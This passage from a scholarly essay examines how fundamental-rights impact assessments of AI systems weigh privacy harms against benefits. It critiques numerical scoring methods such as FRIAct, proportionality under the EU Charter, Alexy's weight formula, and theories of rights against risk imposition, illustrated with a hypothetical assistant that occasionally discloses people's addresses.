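Mantelero's criticisms of existing tools show how numerical scores can go wrong. In the Canadian government's tool for assessing algorithms, effects on rights account for at most 20 of the 126 points in the raw impact score. The tool adds three points if the people affected are particularly vulnerable and four if the system creates barriers for people with disabilities, with no explanation for the difference. The Alan Turing Institute's proposal for the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method scored the number of people affected in fixed bands, the lowest of which went up to 10,000. A health system that discriminated against all 5,000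 people with a rare disease in a country would therefore have got the lowest score on this measure.

### FRIAct's scores

Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, take the opposite approach. Their method, FRIAct, gives each right a numerical score. Assessors rate the intensity of the worst plausible harm, the effort of putting it right and the likelihood of an error that affects the right, each from 1 to 10. They also fill in a questionnaire about the system's design, which produces a score for the system as a whole. Before launch, the calculation for each right is:

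severity = (intensity + effort) / 2

impact = severity × likelihood

final score = 0.3 × questionnaire score + 0.7 × impact

The questionnaire score is converted to a scale of 1 to 100 for the last step. A system with a final score below 50 passes. If the score is at least 50 but below 75, the company must reduce or monitor the risk, and a system that scores 75 or more can't go ahead as planned.

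Cosentini and colleagues demonstrate the method on LoanLens, a fictitious system that helps a bank decide on personal loans. They give a wrongful refusal the maximum intensity of 10 for its effect on human dignity, because it can undermine a person's sense of agency and worth. They give it 6 for its effect on the right to marry and found a family. They set effort at 2 and likelihood at 1 for every right, because bank staff can override the system. Dignity therefore has a severity of 6 and an impact of 6 out of 100. With a questionnaire score of 31, the final score is 13.5, which passes easily.

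The arithmetic is transparent, but the most important inputs are judgements. Cosentini and colleagues explain each intensity score in a few sentences, and another team could just as reasonably have chosen 5 for dignity. They call the 30/70 weights "of course arbitrary", as are the thresholds, and offer them as a starting point.

A deeper problem is that the intensity scale can't rate torture as worse than a wrongful loan refusal. The matrix also covers the prohibition of torture, but the loan refusal already gets a 10, the maximum score. Perhaps a 10 means only the worst violation of that particular right. In that case scores for different rights aren't comparable, and it is hard to see why they should all have the same pass mark.

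FRIAct would also pass the assistant almost automatically. Suppose the assessors give a disclosure an intensity of 8 and an effort of 9, so its severity is 8.5. A one-in-a-million chance gets a likelihood of 1, so the impact is 8.5 out of 100. No system with a likelihood of 1 can have an impact above 10 or a final score above 37. Such a system passes before launch however severe the harm would be, unless an answer to the questionnaire blocks it.

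The likelihood scale distorts the result in the other direction. An almost certain harm scores 10 and a one-in-a-million harm scores 1, so the method gives the first only ten times the weight of the second, even though it is nearly a million times as probable. Multiplying a likelihood score by a severity score, each from 1 to 10, therefore doesn't give the expected harm.

### Getting ratios from choices

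Gasiola, Cen and Zufall are more optimistic about turning rankings into quantities. When a court decides in a particular case that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business, it ranks the two. An observer who collected enough of these decisions could work out how courts weigh different factors. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall add that much of economics assumes that people's rankings reflect underlying quantities.

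Rankings alone don't reveal those quantities, no matter how many rankings we have. If a court ranks A as worse than B and B as worse than C, the severities could be 3, 2 and 1, or 1,000, 2 and 1. Economists learn more by asking people to choose between gambles. Suppose a user would keep the assistant if her yearly chance of a disclosure were up to one in 100,000, and would give it up at any higher chance. For her, a disclosure is 100,000 times as bad as a year's use is good. The example's figures of 1,000 units and 0.01 units have the same ratio, so choices like hers could in principle supply them.

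They would measure how much this user minds a disclosure. Another user might draw the line at one in ten million, and an assessor would need a further principle to combine their answers. Most people also have trouble telling such small probabilities apart. The 20 million non-users get no benefit from the assistant, so the company can't ask them this question and would have to offer them something else. How much someone minds is also only one of Malgieri and Santos's three groups of parameters. A person used to surveillance may barely mind it, but that doesn't make it a minor interference.

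### Money as a unit

If assessors could express severity in euros, they could compare it directly with benefits and costs. According to Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, the European Commission decided against this in its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, saying that effects on fundamental rights couldn't be quantified, at least not in money. They reply that courts do award money for infringements of some rights, including the rights to life and to data protection. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay 400 euros to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU.

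Such an award may not give an assessor the figure they need, because damages compensate a person for what they have suffered, and that can differ from how serious the infringement was. In a 2023 case, the Austrian postal company had inferred a man's likely political sympathies from data about him, and he reported feeling upset and exposed. The Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR entitles a person to compensation only if they have suffered damage, although the damage needn't be serious. The woman who never learns that a stranger has her address would therefore probably receive nothing, but that wouldn't mean the disclosure had a severity of zero.

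Damages differ from severity in other ways too. According to Malgieri and Santos, the Court has ruled that claimants can't count the same harm several times just because one act broke several provisions, but they suggest that breaking several rules with different purposes can make an interference more serious. A court that finds damage also has to settle on an amount, even if no amount is equivalent to what happened. The award in *Bindl* shows that a court can choose a sum to close a case, but not that paying it would justify the infringement.

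Fines are no better as a measure of severity. The GDPR sets the maximum fine at the higher of 10 million euros and 2 per cent of worldwide turnover for some breaches, and the higher of 20 million euros and 4 per cent for others. These two tiers are evidence that lawmakers consider some breaches more serious than others. But a large company can face a far higher fine than a small one for the same breach, and regulators also consider intent and deterrence.

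Awards and fines are therefore better evidence of which infringements are more severe than of how much more severe they are. If the same court consistently awards more for one type of harm than for another, that is some reason to think it considers the first more serious. But an award of 4,000 euros is no reason to think the infringement was ten times as severe as Bindl's.

Treating court awards as prices would also greatly change the assistant's assessment, even though the assistant and the people it exposes would be the same and only the source of the figures would differ. Suppose courts award 400 euros per disclosure and each user would pay 10 euros for a year's use. The expected harm is then 40,000 euros a year and the benefit is 800 million euros, so the benefit is 20,000 times the harm instead of eight times. The two would be equal only if courts awarded 8 million euros per disclosure.

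### How precise severity has to be

An assessor doesn't always need an exact severity figure. The assistant's break-even severity is 8,000 units, so the assessor only has to judge whether a disclosure is more or less than 800,000 times as bad as a year's use is good. If every reasonable estimate fell between 500 and 3,000 units, the disagreement wouldn't affect the result.

An honest assessment would report that range and the break-even point instead of a single score. For harms that mostly consist of lost money or time, the range may be narrow enough to be useful. The evidence supports ranking the disclosure of a home address as more severe than a leaked lunch appointment and less severe than a leaked address that leads to an attack, but it doesn't support any particular ratio between the harm of that disclosure and the value of a year of convenience.

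## What is lost when a rights infringement is entered as a cost?

Suppose assessors could settle these disagreements and agree on an exact severity for a disclosure. A regulator who thinks privacy matters far more than convenience might then choose 10,000 units instead of 1,000, so that the assistant fails.

But if an update then makes the assistant ten times as useful to each user, the benefit rises to 8,000,000 units and the assistant passes as easily as it did at the start.

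| Severity of a disclosure | Benefit per user | Expected harm | Total benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 800,000 | Passes |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | Fails |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 8,000,000 | Passes |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 100,000,000 | 8,000,000 | Fails |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 100,000,000 | 160,000,000 | Passes |

With 100 expected disclosures and 80 million users, the assistant passes whenever

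benefit per user > severity / 800,000

so for any finite severity, some level of benefit outweighs it. Meanwhile, nothing changes for the 20 non-users whose information the assistant reveals each year.

Extra beneficiaries have the same effect if they don't add disclosures. In the second row, the assistant fails by 200,000 units. If the company used the assistant's traffic data to give free directions to people who share nothing with it, and each of them gained 0.01 units, the assistant would pass with just over 20 million such people. New users who faced the usual risk wouldn't help, because at this severity each adds as much expected harm as benefit.

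If the benefits of a product are large enough, they can therefore outweigh any finite penalty for infringing a right. An infinite penalty would prevent this, but it creates other problems when the infringement is possible rather than certain.

### Minimising infringements

Another problem arises regardless of the size of the penalty. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two ways of taking rights into account. The first, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights", treats infringements as bad outcomes that everyone should keep to a minimum. On his own view, rights are side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing infringements.

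Suppose a thief has stolen two users' addresses and is about to publish them. He offers to delete both if the company publishes a third person's address. Someone who wants to minimise infringements should accept. On Nozick's view the company must refuse, even though two people will then lose their privacy. Raising the penalty for each disclosure from 1,000 units to 1,000,000 would not make the minimiser refuse, because one disclosure would still count as half as bad as two.

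Nozick's example, retold by Essential Scholars (2022), is a mob that will violate many people's rights unless someone violates the rights of one innocent person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he held that one person may not kill another even if that is the only way to stop a murderer from killing three.

This can look paradoxical, because if killing is so bad, it seems we should have as little of it as possible. According to the same entry, the paradox depends on two assumptions: that killing is wrong because of its results, and that the bad results of several killings add up. Nozick rejects both by appealing to the separateness of persons. When one person loses for the sake of others, there is no larger social being that gets something in return.

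A utilitarian can answer that this argument needs no social being. It may be rational to reduce total costs no matter who bears them. A person who puts up with a sore arm to avoid an illness would then be applying this rule in the special case where both costs are their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Nozick's material is suggestive but not a compelling case for constraints. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that he moves from "to some extent" to "entirely" without justification. The fact that people lead separate lives may limit how far others can use them without ruling out every such use. Nozick left open whether a constraint may be violated to avoid a "catastrophic moral horror".

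### Most legal rights can be limited

Lawyers make the more practical objection that few legal rights work as Nozick describes. EU law treats some rights as absolute, such as the prohibition of torture, but lets lawmakers limit the right to privacy for good enough reasons. If judges already weigh privacy against other interests, an assessor who does the same isn't obviously abandoning rights.

Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, reproduced on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 52* page, sets the conditions for limiting a right. The Charter is addressed to EU institutions and to member states applying EU law, so the city council from the earlier example illustrates these conditions better than the company does. Suppose EU law applies and the council wants its version of the assistant to read claimants' bank statements to find undeclared income.

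| Condition | Question for the council |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Does a law allow the council to read the statements? |
| Essence | Does the measure leave the core of claimants' privacy intact? |
| Legitimate aim | Is preventing benefit fraud an objective of general interest, or does it protect other people's rights? |
| Suitability | Does reading the statements help to find undeclared income? |
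| Necessity | Could the council find as much in a less intrusive way, such as by asking banks for yearly totals? |
| Balance | Is the aim important enough to justify such a serious interference? |

The essence of a right is a core that lawmakers may not touch for any reason. Koen Lenaerts, writing in a personal capacity while President of the EU's Court of Justice, argues in *Limits on Limitations* (2019) that courts should examine this core before they balance anything. His main example is *Schrems*, a 2015 case about a Commission decision that let companies transfer personal data to the United States. American authorities had general access to the content of people's communications, and people had no legal remedy. The Court struck down the decision without weighing these facts against American national security.

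A year earlier, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court had examined a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications but not their content. It found that the directive left the essence of privacy intact, but struck it down as disproportionate because the interference was serious and the directive lacked clear rules to limit it.

How much the essence of a right protects in practice is less certain. *The Essence of Rights* (2019) finds that national courts rarely hold that a measure has breached the essence, and have avoided setting concrete criteria for where the core of a right ends. A lawyer could therefore argue either way about whether the council breaches the essence by reading every line of a claimant's bank statements.

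### Alexy's formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy sets out the best-known theory of the last three conditions in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*. He regards constitutional rights as principles, which require people to realise something as far as possible given the facts and the other principles that apply. Principles therefore inevitably conflict, and judges have to balance them.

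His examples come from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. A law that made falconers pass a shooting examination failed the suitability test, since learning to shoot doesn't make anyone better at falconry. A ban on puffed-rice Easter rabbits, which shoppers might mistake for chocolate, failed the necessity test, because a label would have protected shoppers just as well.

When neither test settles the matter, judges have to compare how much each principle would suffer. Alexy expresses this as a formula:

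W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

I₁ is how seriously a measure interferes with one principle, and I₂ is how much the measure matters for the competing principle. A is the importance of each principle in the abstract, and R is how reliable the evidence is about the measure's effects on that principle. Judges rate interferences as light, moderate or serious, which Alexy represents as 1, 2 and 4. The first principle prevails if W is above 1, and the second prevails if W is below 1. If W is exactly 1, there is a stalemate and the state may choose.

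The satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic army reservist a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression. The first insult was one of a series of joking descriptions of various people, and the Court saw it as at most a moderate interference with the reservist's rights. If the other factors are equal, W is 4/2 = 2, and the magazine didn't have to pay for that insult. The Court found the second insult seriously humiliating, so W is 4/4 = 1, and it let the award stand for that insult.

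The formula has the same weakness as a risk matrix. Any numbers in the right order give the same verdict when only the intensities differ, but the choice of numbers can change the verdict when the reliability of the evidence differs too. Suppose the evidence for a serious interference is half as reliable as the evidence for a moderate one. On Alexy's scale the two sides tie, since 4 × 0.5 = 2. If "serious" counted as 3, the moderate interference would prevail. Alexy replies that the numbers stand for statements such as "this interference is serious", and that judges have to defend those statements with arguments. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that his account doesn't represent how the proportionality test works even in German law.

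### How balancing differs from comparing totals

Alexy's formula looks much like a risk assessment because it multiplies intensity, which resembles severity, by the reliability of the evidence, which resembles a probability. But a proportionality test differs from the assistant's sum in several ways.

Some of the legal conditions for interfering with a right don't depend on how large the benefits are. If no law allows the council to read bank statements, it may not read them, however much money that would save. In the assistant's assessment, a large enough benefit can outweigh any infringement, including one that no law allows.

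Suitability and necessity resemble cost-benefit analysis. Alexy describes both as tests of Pareto-optimality: they rule out a measure when one interest could do better without making the other worse off. A cost-benefit analyst who compared all the available designs would reject the same measures. The two tests add something only when an assessor considers a single design on its own, as in the assistant's case.

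The two methods also differ over which benefits count. The sum automatically includes every user's convenience, whereas Article 52(1) first requires someone to show that the measure serves an objective of general interest or protects other people's rights. Commercial benefits can still count, since the Charter also protects the freedom to conduct a business.

The largest difference is in the balancing. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), the Court of Justice held that only the fight against serious crime can justify a serious interference with privacy. Spanish police wanted the names of people who had used SIM cards in a stolen phone, and because this interference wasn't serious, fighting ordinary crime could justify it. If it had been serious, the prospect of solving ten thousand bicycle thefts would presumably not have justified it, whereas when costs and benefits are added up, ten thousand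 small gains can outweigh one large loss. However, Alexy's formula allows a judge to rate the convenience of 80 million people as a very important aim. Whether that would be a mistake depends on when the claims of many people may be added together.

Finally, a proportionality test applies to a measure that somebody has chosen, such as reading the statements, and doesn't obviously apply to accidents. No law provides for the council to send a claimant's address to a stranger, so such a disclosure could hardly count as a justified limitation of her rights. Courts can still consider the risk of accidents when they review a measure's safeguards. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court found the essence of data protection intact partly because the directive required security measures against accidental loss.

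That judges balance rights therefore gives limited support to the assistant's sum. Some lawyers object even to balancing. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* describes two common criticisms, that it deprives rights of their force and that it gives judges power that belongs to parliaments. One alternative is to guarantee a minimum level of each right and not balance the rest. Alexy objects that a state could then interfere seriously with a right for a trivial reason, as long as it left the minimum intact.

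It also matters who does the balancing. In the *Titanic* case, an independent court rated both the insult and the award, but *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* would have developers and deployers apply proportionality to their own systems.

### Does avoiding harm come first?

Another way to protect people is to keep comparing harms and benefits but give harms priority. Gregory Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, defends this approach. Keating, an American legal scholar, distinguishes three standards of precaution in American law:

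- *Cost-justified*: reduce a risk until further precautions would cost more than the harm they prevent.
- *Feasible*: reduce a significant risk as far as possible without endangering the activity's long-term survival. The Clean Air Act takes this approach to hazardous pollutants.
- *Safe*: reduce a risk until it is no longer significant, whatever the cost. For pesticide residues on food, the law requires "reasonable certainty that no harm will result".

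The earlier safeguard, which halves the assistant's disclosures at a cost of 30,000 units, is cost-justified. Suppose a second safeguard would prevent 40 of the remaining 50 disclosures at a cost of 200,000 units. At a severity of 1,000 units per disclosure, it would prevent only 40,000 units of harm, so it is not cost-justified. The feasible standard requires both safeguards, because the assistant would still produce far more benefit than it costs. The safe standard might require more, depending on whether the remaining risk of one in ten million per person is significant.

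Keating mainly argues that harms and benefits affect people's lives differently. A serious injury is bad for almost anyone, whatever they want to do with their life, but the value of a benefit depends much more on the person. Extraordinary hand-eye coordination is essential to a tennis professional but largely wasted on a law professor. Some benefits are even impositions, as when someone plays beautiful music under your window and then bills you. Keating also argues that weighing costs against benefits makes sense for one person buying a safer car, but not when some people get the benefits and others suffer devastating injuries. In his view, only something of comparable importance can justify a significant risk of such an injury.

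Keating doesn't extend this to every loss. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, a 1910 case, a ship stayed tied to a dock during a storm and damaged it. He thinks it was right to minimise the total damage in that case, because money could fully repair the loss and the shipowner had to pay.

It's unclear how much of this applies to the assistant. Keating's central cases are physical injuries, which impair people's ability to act. A disclosure that helps a violent man find his former wife may end in such an injury, but most disclosures won't. Keating also accepts that people have to bear background risks, because eliminating them would mean ending all activity. If a one-in-a-million risk counts as a background risk, even his strictest standard wouldn't require the company to reduce it.

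### The economists' objection

Many economists and legal scholars think that going beyond cost-justified precaution is wasteful. The second safeguard, for example, costs 5,000 units for each disclosure it prevents, although a disclosure has a severity of only 1,000. In *Against Feasibility Analysis*, Masur and Posner (2010) examined two American regulations based on feasibility and concluded that the approach regulates both too much and too little. It can make a profitable company pay for precautions that achieve very little, and let a struggling one go on causing more harm than good because stricter rules would close it.

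Driesen (2011), in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation*, replies that spending beyond subsistence correlates poorly with welfare. If strict rules mostly reduce such spending, their monetary cost overstates the loss of welfare, unless they cause widespread plant closures. Driesen adds that many of the practical defects Masur and Posner find would also affect cost-benefit analysis.

This reply works less well when the resources could prevent harm elsewhere. If another company could prevent disclosures for 1,000 units each, the 200,000 units that prevent 40 disclosures here would prevent 200 there. Giving harm priority over benefit can't settle this, because either choice leaves some harm unprevented. Keating points out that people don't calculate this way when miners are trapped underground, and he thinks solidarity makes their response reasonable. But nobody can identify in advance the 40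 people whom the second safeguard would protect, so it is less clear that solidarity is a reason to protect them rather than the other 200.

Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, object more generally that any method that gives weight to something other than people's welfare will sometimes prefer an outcome that is worse for everyone. Suppose two versions of the assistant leave everybody equally well off, but one leaks a woman's address to a stranger who deletes it unread, and she never finds out. An assessor who gives independent weight to rights must score the leaking version lower. Now suppose the leaking version also gives everyone a small payment. If scores change gradually as people gain money, the assessor will still prefer the other version when the payment is small enough, even though everyone, including the woman,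 would be better off with the leaking one.

The result assumes that the method scores whole outcomes and that the score varies continuously with at least one good, as Kaplow and Shavell (2004) explain in a reply to critics. A finite penalty for infringements meets these assumptions, and it has two faults. A large enough benefit outweighs the right, and the penalty can outweigh a small benefit even when the right-holder herself would gain. Nozick's constraints aren't scores for outcomes, so the proof doesn't cover them, but unless the people concerned waive their rights, these constraints can also forbid acts that would benefit everyone.

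### Putting rights into the consequences

Someone who wants to keep the calculation can instead include who did what to whom in the description of an outcome, a strategy philosophers call consequentialising. The company can then rank "we published a woman's address" as a worse outcome than "a thief published a woman's address". Nozick himself observed in 1968 that the failure of utilitarianism doesn't show that every theory with something to maximise must fail.

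Suppose the company counts its own infringements three times as heavily as other people's. In the thief's deal, publishing one address now counts as 3,000 units of harm, while letting the thief publish two counts as 2,000, so the company refuses, as Nozick thinks it should. But if the thief has four addresses, the comparison is 3,000 against 4,000 and the company accepts, because the extra weight is still a finite penalty that enough infringements by others can outweigh.

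Giving extra weight to the company's own infringements also fails when all the infringements are its own. Suppose the company can stop the assistant from revealing two addresses next month only by deliberately publishing one today. The extra weight applies to all three, so by this calculation the company should publish, which a side constraint would forbid. A defender can add more weight for what the company does deliberately, or for what it does now. With enough adjustments, the calculation can give the same results as any constraint. But the assessor must already know what the right forbids to choose the adjustments, so the calculation can't help anyone find that out.

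The new weights also depend on who is deciding. The company counts its own disclosures three times as heavily as the thief's, but a regulator comparing the two has no reason to. A public risk assessment needs a figure that both can use. The weights also do not change the original verdict. All 100 disclosures are the company's own, so the expected harm rises to 300,000 units, but the assistant still passes.

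## Does exposing someone to a risk already infringe a right?

So far, only the disclosures, about 100 a year, have counted as infringements. But if the company infringes a person's right merely by putting their privacy at risk, it infringes 100 million people's rights every year.

For most of them, this would be a *pure* risk imposition, meaning that the harm never happens and the person at risk doesn't know about the risk. The usual example is Russian roulette. A man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at someone asleep and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire and the sleeper never finds out. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, points out that this still has the features of a rights infringement. The gunman's enjoyment, however great, couldn't justify it. A bystander could have used force to stop him, and a court could punish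 him.

Negligence law gives people no claim unless they suffer harm. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2023) proposes letting people sue over a foreseeable and unreasonable risk even if it causes no harm.

### Is a risk itself a harm?

If being at risk were itself a harm, the right not to be harmed would cover it. Counting this harm might also make the assistant's total harm exceed its benefit. The benefit is 700,000 units greater than the expected harm, so exposure alone would only need to harm each of the 100 million people by more than 0.007 units, which is less than a user gains from a year's use.

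The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so anyone who imposes one on them makes them worse off. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) adapts one of her examples. An airline lets a full plane take off with a defect that could bring it down in bad conditions. Even if the plane lands safely, it makes sense to say that the airline did something bad to every passenger.

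In *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), John Oberdiek asks why exposing others to risk needs a justification. He bases his answer on autonomy. People have an interest in having enough acceptable options, and a risk takes some away, just as a hidden trap takes away the option of walking safely down a path. His account fits the assistant quite well. A man who never signed up for the assistant may want to email his new address to a friend without putting that information at risk. If the friend uses the assistant, the man has lost that option, whether he knows it or not.

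Steigleder doubts that lost options explain what is wrong with imposing risks, and points to the danger instead. Holes in a pavement limit where people can walk even if workers mark them clearly and leave a safe way round, but pedestrians then have little to complain about.

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry, in *Risk, Harm, Interests, and Rights*, denies that imposing a risk is a form of harm. Steigleder illustrates Perry's reasoning with a toxin that sickens a quarter of the workers exposed to it, those with a trait that nobody can identify. The 25 per cent figure describes the group, but each worker either has the trait and falls ill or lacks it and stays well, so the risk adds nothing to what happens to him. Perry later accepted that this reasoning applies only to some risks, since a toxin might instead leave every worker more vulnerable to a later illness.

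Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* reaches the same conclusion for two meanings of "risk". If a risk is somebody's estimate, it exists only in that person's mind. Suppose a woman aims a revolver at a stranger, reasonably believing that one of its six chambers holds a bullet, when the round is a blank. Her estimate of one in six does nothing to him. If a risk is instead a fact about the world, it is hard to say when the harm begins. Rowe imagines a lottery machine with twenty balls that fires a gun at a man if it draws number 13. Someone who cared only about the man's interests, and knew for certain that another ball would come up, would pay nothing to remove the risk.

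Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies with a third meaning of risk, the degree of belief an ideal reasoner would have if they knew as much about the relevant facts as anyone possibly could. Risk then doesn't depend on what anyone actually believes, just as the temperature can make it unsafe to go for a run whether or not anyone knows it. If perfect prediction is possible, the ideal reasoner gives number 13 a probability of zero, so the man was never at risk and the example doesn't support Rowe's argument.

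With this reply, the claim that risks are harms is consistent but not very useful to an assessor. An ideal reasoner who knew the assistant's code and everybody's messages might be able to predict most of the disclosures. In that case, nearly all of the 100 million people were never at risk, so the company didn't harm them. Whether the company harmed them would depend on how predictable its software is in principle, which the assessor can't find out. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, concludes that risks are themselves harmful only in a narrow range of cases.

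But a company can wrong people without harming them, and Rowe agrees that the woman with the revolver wrongs the stranger. Steigleder explains why. Suppose a man aims a pistol at a friend and pulls the trigger without knowing whether it is loaded, and it turns out to be empty. He still shouldn't have done it, because people have to act on what they can reasonably assume at the time, and he couldn't rule out killing his friend. The company can't rule out a disclosure for any of the 100 million people either, so each of them might have a complaint even if the risk did them no harm.

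### The paralysis problem

McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997) defends what he calls the Risk Thesis, that people have a right against others imposing risks of harm on them. Almost everything people do imposes some risk on somebody, so this right would seem to forbid almost everything, which is the paralysis problem. Smith's example is making toast, which has a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour.

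If people had an absolute right not to be exposed to risk, it would be wrong even to keep a friend's address in a phone, since a thief might steal the phone and read it. Nozick thought risk posed serious problems for any theory of natural rights. Thomson rejected the Risk Thesis, which says that people have a right not to have risks of harm imposed on them, partly because it would turn trivial acts into rights infringements.

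### A right against high risks

The simplest solution is to say that people have a right only against risks above some threshold. If the threshold is one in 500,000, ordinary Russian roulette infringes a right but making toast does not. The assistant's yearly risk of one in a million is also below the threshold.

Nobody has a convincing account of where the threshold should be, and it is unclear which risk to compare with it. A yearly risk of one in a million adds up to about one in 20,000 over fifty years. If the assistant runs 500 errands a year for a user, the same yearly risk is one in 500 million per errand. Whether the assistant infringes the user's right against high risks then depends on whether the assessor counts by the errand, the year or the lifetime. Property rights don't have thresholds like this, since stealing a hairpin infringes the owner's right just as stealing a car does.

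Smith adds a version of Russian roulette in which the gunman picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a single bullet. The chance of killing the sleeper is one in 600,000, below the threshold. But it is still wrong for him to do this for fun, and a bystander is still permitted to stop him.

McCarthy objects that a threshold for individual risk ignores how many people are exposed. Suppose a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, which exposes one neighbour to a one-in-100,000 risk of death, or pour it into a river, which exposes a million people to a one-in-a-million risk each. If the threshold falls between these two risks, the first option infringes a right and the second infringes none, although the second is far more likely to kill someone. The assistant raises the same problem because it can expose 100 million people to a small risk each.

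### Infringing rights with a good reason

McCarthy prefers to accept that people infringe each other's rights all the time, usually with a good enough reason. He thinks someone may infringe a right if the good that results sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. He measures the burden of a risk by its expected harm, so everyday risks need very little justification. Speeding needs a stronger reason, such as getting a badly injured person to hospital. Normally nothing could justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without their consent.

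The assistant puts a burden of 0.001 units on each person, and each user gains ten times as much. The non-users gain nothing, so other people's gains have to justify the burden on them. McCarthy mentions a further condition from Thomson that might apply, which is that at least one person must gain more than the right-holder loses. If the infringement is a disclosure, the assistant doesn't meet this condition, because the woman whose address it reveals loses far more than any user gains. If the infringement is the exposure to risk, the assistant easily meets the condition, because each user gains 0.01 units and the right-holder loses 0.001. McCarthy holds that the expected consequences of an act determine whether it is permissible, so he would apply the condition to the exposure.

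His right against risk therefore makes little difference to whether the company may launch the assistant. He measures burdens by expected harm, so his test is close to the assessor's sum, except that "sufficiently outweighs" may require more than a small surplus. The right matters more for the company's other duties. The company ought to ask for people's consent unless that would be unduly difficult, and it may owe them compensation.

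Smith objects that McCarthy makes it too easy to justify infringing a right. If a neighbour has a right that you not make toast, because doing so exposes them to a tiny risk, it seems odd that wanting toast could be a good enough reason to infringe it. McCarthy suspects that this reaction is left over from the mistaken belief that rights are absolute. He also thinks people may not take tiny risks to very large numbers of people seriously enough.

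He has more trouble with small risks that seem clearly wrong. A Sunday drive and a game of Russian roulette with a million chambers could impose the same risk of death and give the same pleasure, but most people would allow only the drive. McCarthy suggests that the gunman intends to impose the risk, while the driver merely foresees it. Smith responds with a case in which someone offers to make toast for a man with a broken toaster if he plays low-risk Russian roulette on a neighbour. The man has no wish to endanger anyone, but that hardly makes pulling the trigger any better. Intentions therefore can't explain most of the difference between the drive and the roulette.

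### Risks the agent can control

Steigleder starts from two rights. People have a right not to be exposed to a risk of relevant harm without sufficient reason. But they also have a right, within limits, to do things that impose risks on others, because a general ban would restrict their freedom too much.

Steigleder therefore divides risks into two types. People may generally impose *F-risks* (risks to freedom), because banning them would restrict freedom disproportionately. Some F-risks are risks of harms that normally don't happen and would be minor or easy to make good. For example, you may drink coffee while reading a borrowed book if you are careful and can afford a new copy, but not if the book is a signed first edition. Others are risks of grave harms that the person acting can control well enough to be sufficiently certain that they won't happen. He includes careful driving among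 these.

Every other risk is a *W-risk* (a risk to well-being), including uncontrolled risks of serious harm and risks of a disaster that would affect a great many people at once. Nobody may impose a W-risk without a sufficient reason, such as the consent of those affected or a more important right.

A disclosure can be serious and hard to remedy, so whether the assistant imposes an F-risk depends on whether the company can control the risk. A careful driver can be confident of not running anyone over this year, but the company expects about 100 disclosures, so it can't be confident that it won't reveal anyone's address. This suggests that the assistant imposes a W-risk, which the company could justify to users who gave informed consent, but much less easily to the 20 million non-users.

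However, control depends on who counts as the agent. If each of the 80 million users ran a separate copy of the assistant, each could be almost certain that their own copy would reveal nothing that year. The risk to everybody else would be the same, but it would look like an F-risk. The company may deserve the stricter treatment since, unlike a single user, it can fix a fault for everyone. But the distinction between Steigleder's two types then depends partly on how many people one agent's decision affects, as well as on the risk to each person.

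### Normal and abnormal harms

Smith thinks the trouble comes from measuring risk only by probability. He proposes a second measure, normic risk, based on how much special explanation the harm would need if it happened.

Suppose a gunman picks one of 100,000 revolvers and kills the sleeper. The death needs no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber, and this one was as normal a place for it as any other. A winning lottery number needs no special explanation either, however unlikely it was. But if making toast kills a neighbour, people will want to know whether the wiring was faulty, why the fire spread and why nobody put it out.

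Smith ranks possible situations by how normal they are. If the harm occurs in some of the most normal situations in which a person performs an action, the normic risk is as high as it can be, whatever the probability. If the harm occurs only in much less normal situations, the normic risk is low. Smith argues that people have a right that others not expose them to a high normic risk of harm. On his view, low-risk Russian roulette infringes this right, but making toast doesn't.

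He tentatively connects this with responsibility. If making the toast leads to a death, the faulty wiring is partly to blame, but the gunman is fully responsible for killing the sleeper, no matter how many revolvers he had to choose from.

Normic risk also behaves differently in large groups. With probability, it can be likely that someone in a group will be harmed although no particular member is likely to be. With normic risk this can't happen. If it would be normal for someone in the group to come to harm, it would be normal for some particular member to. Smith writes this as

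◊∃xHx → ∃x◊Hx

where ◊ means "there is a high risk that" and Hx means "x is harmed". If everyone in the group faces the same normic risk, the right protects all of them or none of them.

### Is a disclosure a normal outcome?

Smith doesn't discuss AI, and by "harm" he means injury and death, so applying his test to privacy extends it. The answer depends on how the assistant comes to reveal private information.

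Suppose a language model decides on each errand which details to pass on. When it arranges for a buyer to collect a bicycle, it almost always leaves out the addresses of the user's friends, but very occasionally it includes one. Nothing has broken and nobody has attacked the system. An engineer who investigated would find the model doing what it does on every other errand, with a worse result. This case resembles the revolver. Every one of the 100 million people then faces a high normic risk, and the company infringes all their rights even though the probability is one in a million.

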